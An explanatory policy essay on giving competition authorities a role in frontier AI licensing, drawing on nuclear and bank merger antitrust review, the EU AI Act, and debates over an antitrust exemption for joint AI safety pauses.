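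Market power can be dangerous even if every model passes its safety tests. A dominant developer could raise prices, favour its own products or cut off a customer that competes with it. It would also be harder to regulate. If five developers each serve a fifth of the market, withdrawing one licence disrupts 20% of customers, who have four other suppliers. If one developer serves 80%, withdrawing its licence could halt work in hospitals, banks and government offices, so the developer has less reason to fear that the regulator will do it. A hidden flaw in that developer's model would also reach most users at once. If officials write safety rules with the dominant firms, the rules can strengthen those firms and increase their influence over later rules.

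Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) conclude in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that rules set in advance are likely to work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards. They think important parts of the industry are already stable enough to regulate, and that open-source models may only partly substitute for other competition. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests stronger measures, such as barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and Kevin Frazier warn in ProMarket that passive regulators risk letting a few giants buy up young competitors, as happened in social media.

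The opposing view is that this market is still open. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that OpenAI, rather than an older technology giant, is the most visible leader in consumer AI, and that Anthropic seems to have an edge in selling to businesses. Both sides may be partly right, since developers can compete fiercely while depending on the same few suppliers of computing power.

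The argument for putting competition policy first is weakest on catastrophic misuse, because breaking up a dominant developer would not stop a small one from releasing a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The argument therefore supports giving a competition authority a say in safety rules, but not replacing safety tests with competition policy. Ramzanali and Lenhart also want both competition policy and safety tests.

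### Five possible roles

A competition authority could have anything from an advisory role to a veto. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Role | Time | Expertise needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on draft rules | One or two months, during public consultation | Economists who know the AI industry | The licensing body can ignore it |
| Duty to answer the advice | About another month | Safety staff who can explain why a rule is necessary | The answer may be a formality |
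| Review of individual licences | Up to six months each, and years if contested | Lawyers, economists and detailed company data | Delays releases |
| Market studies that trigger revision | About a year, while the rules stay in force | Economists with power to demand data | Harm may be hard to reverse by then |
| Veto over rules | One to several months, plus any appeal | Competition and AI safety | Could block a necessary safety rule |

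A competition authority's advice on draft rules costs little and can save firms a lot of money. Suppose a draft rule requires every developer to own a secure testing facility that costs $20 million. The authority might point out that renting time in a shared facility for $500,000 would protect the public equally well. A large developer might never raise this point, because it already owns such a facility.

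A duty to answer would require the licensing body to accept the competition authority's advice or publish its reasons for rejecting it. The British government has similarly committed to respond within 90 days to recommendations from the Competition and Markets Authority's market studies. To prevent empty replies, a law could require the licensing body to say which alternatives it considered and what evidence showed they were less safe. Courts and legislators could then examine the reasoning.

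Reviewing every licence for its effect on competition would mostly waste time, because a new model usually gives customers more choice. Review makes more sense when the applicant controls something its rivals need, such as computing power, or when the licensing body plans to refuse a newcomer.

Market studies can detect harm that a rule's drafters did not predict. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies in January 2024, and its staff reported a year later. An authority could study the licensing regime every two years, using records of who applied, how long they waited and who gave up. If first-time applicants waited twice as long as established developers with similar models, for example, the licensing body would have six months to revise its procedures. The safety duties should stay in force in the meantime, because a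 gap in waiting times does not justify suspending a test for biological weapons risk.

A veto is the only one of these powers that could stop an anticompetitive rule when the licensing body insists on it. But the competition authority would have to weigh a loss of competition against a chance of catastrophe, which its normal work doesn't prepare it to do. A milder power would let it send a disputed rule back for a second decision within 30 days, or refer the dispute to elected politicians.

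### Antitrust review of nuclear plants

American nuclear law combined safety licensing with competition review for decades. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 provided for antitrust review of commercial reactors, but for years the Atomic Energy Commission licensed full-sized power plants as research and demonstration projects, which exempted them from the review. Town-owned utilities and rural cooperatives objected. Many depended on large private utilities for transmission lines, and they feared that those utilities would also keep the benefits of cheap nuclear power to themselves. Congress extended the review to such plants in 1970.

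Under the amended section 105, the Commission sent each application for a construction permit to the Attorney General, who had up to 180 days to advise whether the licence would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". This standard could cover a utility that had not broken any law. The Commission published the advice and held a hearing if the Attorney General recommended one or an affected party requested one with good reason. It then made its own finding, and could grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. It could also consider the area's need for power. A second review took place before the plant began operating, but only if the utility's activities had changed significantly.

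Most applicants with a competition problem negotiated conditions with the Justice Department to avoid a hearing. They typically agreed to sell neighbouring utilities a share of the plant, carry those utilities' electricity on their lines or share reserve capacity. Some of these arrangements have lasted. Public utilities in Florida still own about 15% of the second reactor at St. Lucie, which Florida Power & Light operates.

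Contested cases took much longer. For the Midland plant in Michigan, the Attorney General recommended a hearing in 1971. A licensing board ruled for the utility in 1975, and an appeal board reversed the decision at the end of 1977. In 1981 another appeal board ordered Alabama Power to offer a rural cooperative a share of its Farley plant, whose first reactor had already been in commercial operation for more than three years. The cooperative never took a share. These disputes did not always delay construction, because the 1970 law let the Commission issue some permits before finishing the antitrust review.

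The Energy Policy Act of 2005 ended antitrust review for all new applications. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing in 1975, had asked for the change because it thought the review duplicated other agencies' work. Access to transmission lines, the main bottleneck, had also become less of a problem. In 1996 the federal energy regulator ordered utilities to open their lines to competitors on equal terms, so small utilities no longer had to win access one licence at a time. The 2005 law left existing licence conditions in place.

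An AI regulator could copy the division of labour, in which competition lawyers gave advice and the licensing body decided, but it should not copy the timing. A 180-day review is about 1% of a reactor's 40-year licence, but about half the commercial life of a model that its developer replaces after a year. The regulator could instead issue the licence once a model passed its safety tests and add any competition conditions later.

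Such conditions could help when a cloud company also develops models. A condition might require the company to rent computing to rivals on the same terms it gives its own researchers. However, the nuclear experience suggests that a general rule on access would work better than negotiating each licence separately.

### Bank mergers

The Justice Department has a stronger position in American bank regulation. Under a 1960 law, a bank regulator had to obtain reports on how a proposed merger would affect competition, but could disregard them. In 1961 the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, approved a merger between Philadelphia's second- and third-largest commercial banks even though three other agencies had predicted substantial harm to competition. The Justice Department sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the merger in 1963.

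Congress adopted a compromise in 1966. The bank regulator still decides, but it may approve a merger that would substantially reduce competition only if the benefits to the community clearly outweigh the harm. The Justice Department normally has 30 days to report on the merger and, after approval, another 30 days to sue. A lawsuit suspends the merger unless the court decides otherwise. If the department does not sue in time, the merger is safe from most later antitrust challenges. When a bank is about to fail, the regulator can skip the report and the waiting period.

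From 1995 until the Justice Department abandoned the guidelines in 2024, officials also used a screen based on market concentration. They squared each bank's percentage market share and added the results, and generally cleared a merger quickly unless it both raised the total by more than 200 points and brought it above 1,800. A merger between banks with 20% and 5% of a market raises the total by 2 × 20 × 5 = 200, so it would just have passed. A similar screen could let officials skip a full review of most AI licence applications, but they would first have to define the market, because a developer might have 10% of consumer chatbot use and half the market for coding tools.

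The Justice Department's right to sue gives its advice some weight without giving the department a veto. An AI law could similarly let a competition authority challenge a licensing rule in court if the licensing body had ignored an equally safe but less restrictive alternative. Emergency safety measures would take effect immediately, as the rescue of a failing bank does, and the authority could challenge them afterwards.

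### The European reporting duty

The EU AI Act gives competition authorities information but no decision-making power. Article 74 requires national market surveillance authorities, which check that AI systems comply with the Act, to report annually to the European Commission and national competition authorities anything they find that may be relevant to enforcing competition law. The Commission and Parliament had both proposed requiring these reports "without delay" instead of annually.

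This duty could matter more than its modest wording suggests, because market surveillance authorities may see evidence that competition authorities would not. A competition authority normally has to suspect a violation before it can demand a company's internal data, but market surveillance authorities can obtain the documentation and training data of high-risk AI systems, and sometimes their source code, as part of ordinary checks. They might find, for example, that a supplier had designed its system to work badly with rivals' products.

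The duty has gaps as a template for frontier licensing. It doesn't cover whether the safety rules themselves exclude competitors, and competition authorities have no corresponding duty to advise on those rules. A year's delay is also long in this industry. And the Commission, rather than the national authorities, supervises providers of general-purpose models. It is also the EU's main competition enforcer, so it could share information between its own departments, within the limits of its confidentiality rules.

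A licensing law could combine the European duty with the parts of the American precedents that worked. The licensing body would report possible competition problems within, say, 30 days of finding them. The competition authority would comment on every draft rule and receive a published reply. It would also carry out a study every two years and go to court as a last resort. It would review an individual licence only when the applicant controlled an essential input or the licensing body planned to refuse a newcomer. A team of 15 specialists at $350,000 each would cost about $5.3 million a year, far less than it would cost to review every model.

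### Why antitrust law discourages joint safety work

Competition authorities must also decide how far rivals may cooperate on safety. American antitrust law is strictest about agreements that limit what competitors produce, which courts usually condemn "per se", without hearing any justification. Most other agreements between competitors fall under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a court might condemn a joint pause in development per se, because it is an agreement among competitors to stop making and releasing products.

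Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop building similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low but the pause may not hold. A formal agreement is more likely to hold but carries the greatest legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a common auditor that runs the tests and orders pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still limit another company's output.

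Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

The law's effect on less drastic cooperation is harder to measure. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) focuses on distillation by Chinese laboratories, which an American company cannot easily stop alone because the evidence is spread among several companies. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. Regulatory comments by the International Center for Law & Economics mention a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI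 and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models, possibly because of similar concerns. These accounts come from the industry and from supporters of a change in the law, and companies also have commercial reasons to keep secrets from each other. Still, a cautious company lawyer could reasonably advise against sharing information.

Small developers may have the most trouble with unclear rules. The investment firm a16z (2026) argues that a small company may abandon even a lawful collaboration because it could lead to an expensive investigation. No start-up belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

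### The proposed exemption

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to exempt some of this cooperation from antitrust law. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and help each other to reduce six kinds of risk, including theft by countries such as China, help with chemical, biological or cyber weapons, and loss of control over an AI system. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

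The bill has real safeguards. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial" part of its action had another purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the overall security risk. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, and lists support from Google, several AI safety groups and the Heritage Foundation.

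The bill's text is looser than that summary. The clause on price-fixing and boycotts applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements to delay AI. Companies must give notice before such a delay but need not wait for a reply, and the bill doesn't limit how long the delay can last. The government must also keep the notice secret, so a small developer might never learn of an agreement that affected it.

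An earlier version would have given competition officials more power. Under Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a House proposal from June, companies would have notified the FTC as well as the Attorney General. Either could have gone to court if it found that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", even if they were acting in good faith. The July bill dropped the FTC's role and this ground for intervention.

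Congress has not enacted the exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The headline suggests that it did not survive later negotiations. The bill was still moving through Congress in mid-October, by which time the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

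The administration has become a serious obstacle to an antitrust exemption for AI developers. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development. In October the administration called their request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies had asked for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, so officials might still accept a narrower law on sharing information about threats.

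### The cartel objection

Critics fear that companies would use safety as a cover for collusion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and set out another way to organise safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. From the other end of the political spectrum, the Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel".

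Developers can profit from pausing training even if the pause makes nobody safer. Suppose three developers each spend $400 million a month training their next models. None will stop alone, because the others would take its customers. If all three agree to stop for six months, each spends up to $2.4 billion less in that period while its existing models continue to sell. Customers wait longer for better models and may pay more for the old ones. The agreement would look the same whether the companies feared a catastrophe or only wanted to save money, so a court would struggle to decide whether the financial motive was "insubstantial".

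Smaller rivals might benefit from a pause that did not bind them, since they could catch up, but other forms of cooperation could hurt them. If the leading developers shared a list of accounts suspected of distillation, a start-up listed by mistake could lose access to every leading model on the same day. Anyone on such a list should therefore be able to appeal quickly to someone outside the companies.

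The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). They mostly rejected a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to protect the public. The published answers are few and anonymous, so they do not show what antitrust specialists generally believe.

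### Narrower tools

Agencies could start by publishing guidance on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and FTC withdrew their general guidelines on this in December 2024 without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained in comments to the agencies. The two agencies asked for views on new guidelines on 23 February 2026, according to a comment from the Mercatus Center. These could list permitted practices, such as sharing details of a flaw that lets users bypass safeguards, and forbidden ones, such as discussing prices or release dates unrelated to a safety problem.

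Companies can also ask for an opinion before they act. In a business review letter, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC issues similar advisory opinions. An article in ProMarket suggests such letters as a safeguard for coalitions defending against dangerous AI. The letters often take months, though, and do not stop private parties or states from suing. A 15-day procedure for urgent security questions would help. So would publishing each opinion with confidential details removed, because small developers could then rely on the reasoning without paying for opinions of their own.

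Cybersecurity provides a precedent for moving from guidance to law. In April 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Some companies remained nervous, and in December 2015 Congress passed an exemption, on which Schiff and Banks modelled their bill. But sharing information about an attack is much less likely to harm customers than agreeing to delay a product. Congress could exempt information sharing and leave agreements to delay products to a stricter procedure. Even the cyber exemption is temporary. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* that banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035.

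A supervised agreement would suit joint delays better. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the US government sponsor agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find, after consulting the FTC's chair, that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the purpose. Officials can attend the meetings, and the agreement expires unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical equipment supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. For AI, officials could allow each delay only for a named danger and for at most 60 days, and invite small developers and customers to comment on any extension.

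Some AI leaders would go further and create a permanent industry regulator. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Without a similar supervisor, the largest developers could write standards that only they can meet. A competition authority should at least review such a body's membership rules, fees and voting rights.

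Governments could avoid most of these problems by ordering the pause themselves. Felstead notes that companies obeying a legal duty to stop at a specified capability are not conspiring with one another. The government, rather than the leading developers, would then decide when a pause begins, whom it binds and when it ends.

### Delay, expertise and political control

Competition review would further slow a licensing system that may already be slow. Advice on draft rules need not add delay, because the authority can give it during the normal consultation, and market studies would not hold up licensing decisions. For individual licences, the authority could have 30 days to object, and the licence would go ahead if it did not. Without a deadline, a review meant to help small developers could delay their first licences by months.

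Competition officials also know little about dangerous AI capabilities. They might accept a large developer's claim that only an expensive test is safe, or wrongly dismiss a necessary test as a barrier to entry. Nuclear licensing had the reverse problem. The safety regulator knew little about antitrust, so it brought in outside advice. For AI, the competition authority and the licensing body could exchange staff and use the same technical evidence. The competition authority would judge how a rule affected the market, and the licensing body's specialists would judge whether a cheaper alternative was equally safe.

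Political control may be harder to prevent. In January 2025 the British government replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business, as part of a campaign to make regulators promote growth. Two months later President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies. A politically loyal authority with a veto could protect a developer the government favoured from safety rules, or block a licence for one it disliked. Public advice is harder to abuse, because outsiders can check its reasoning and the licensing body can reject it.

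### When more competition means more risk

Competition authorities usually welcome new firms, but each new developer of a dangerous model adds a possible source of catastrophe. In the earlier example, ten developers with full safety duties had about a 1% chance a year of causing at least one catastrophe, twice the chance with five. If regulators attracted the second five by relaxing the standard, and each of those had a 0.3% annual chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 0.1%, the total would be about 2%.

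Doubling the number of developers could add less risk if the newcomers' models offered no new dangerous abilities, and more if rivalry led every developer to rush its testing. A more open market would also make society less dependent on one supplier. Nobody can yet put reliable numbers on these effects.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that remedies such as breaking up companies or requiring them to share data may have unintended consequences for national security. The 1956 AT&T settlement helped later inventors by opening up the company's patents, but an order to share the weights of a dangerous model could also help attackers. Remedies that give access to computing, secure test facilities or ordinary customer data would usually be safer.

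A competition authority should be free to recommend anything that lowers a newcomer's costs without lowering the safety standard, such as shared facilities, simpler forms or faster decisions. If it thinks the standard itself is too strict, it can publish an estimate of the likely harm to competition. But legislators should decide whether to accept more risk in exchange for a more open market, because people who never use these models would share the risk.
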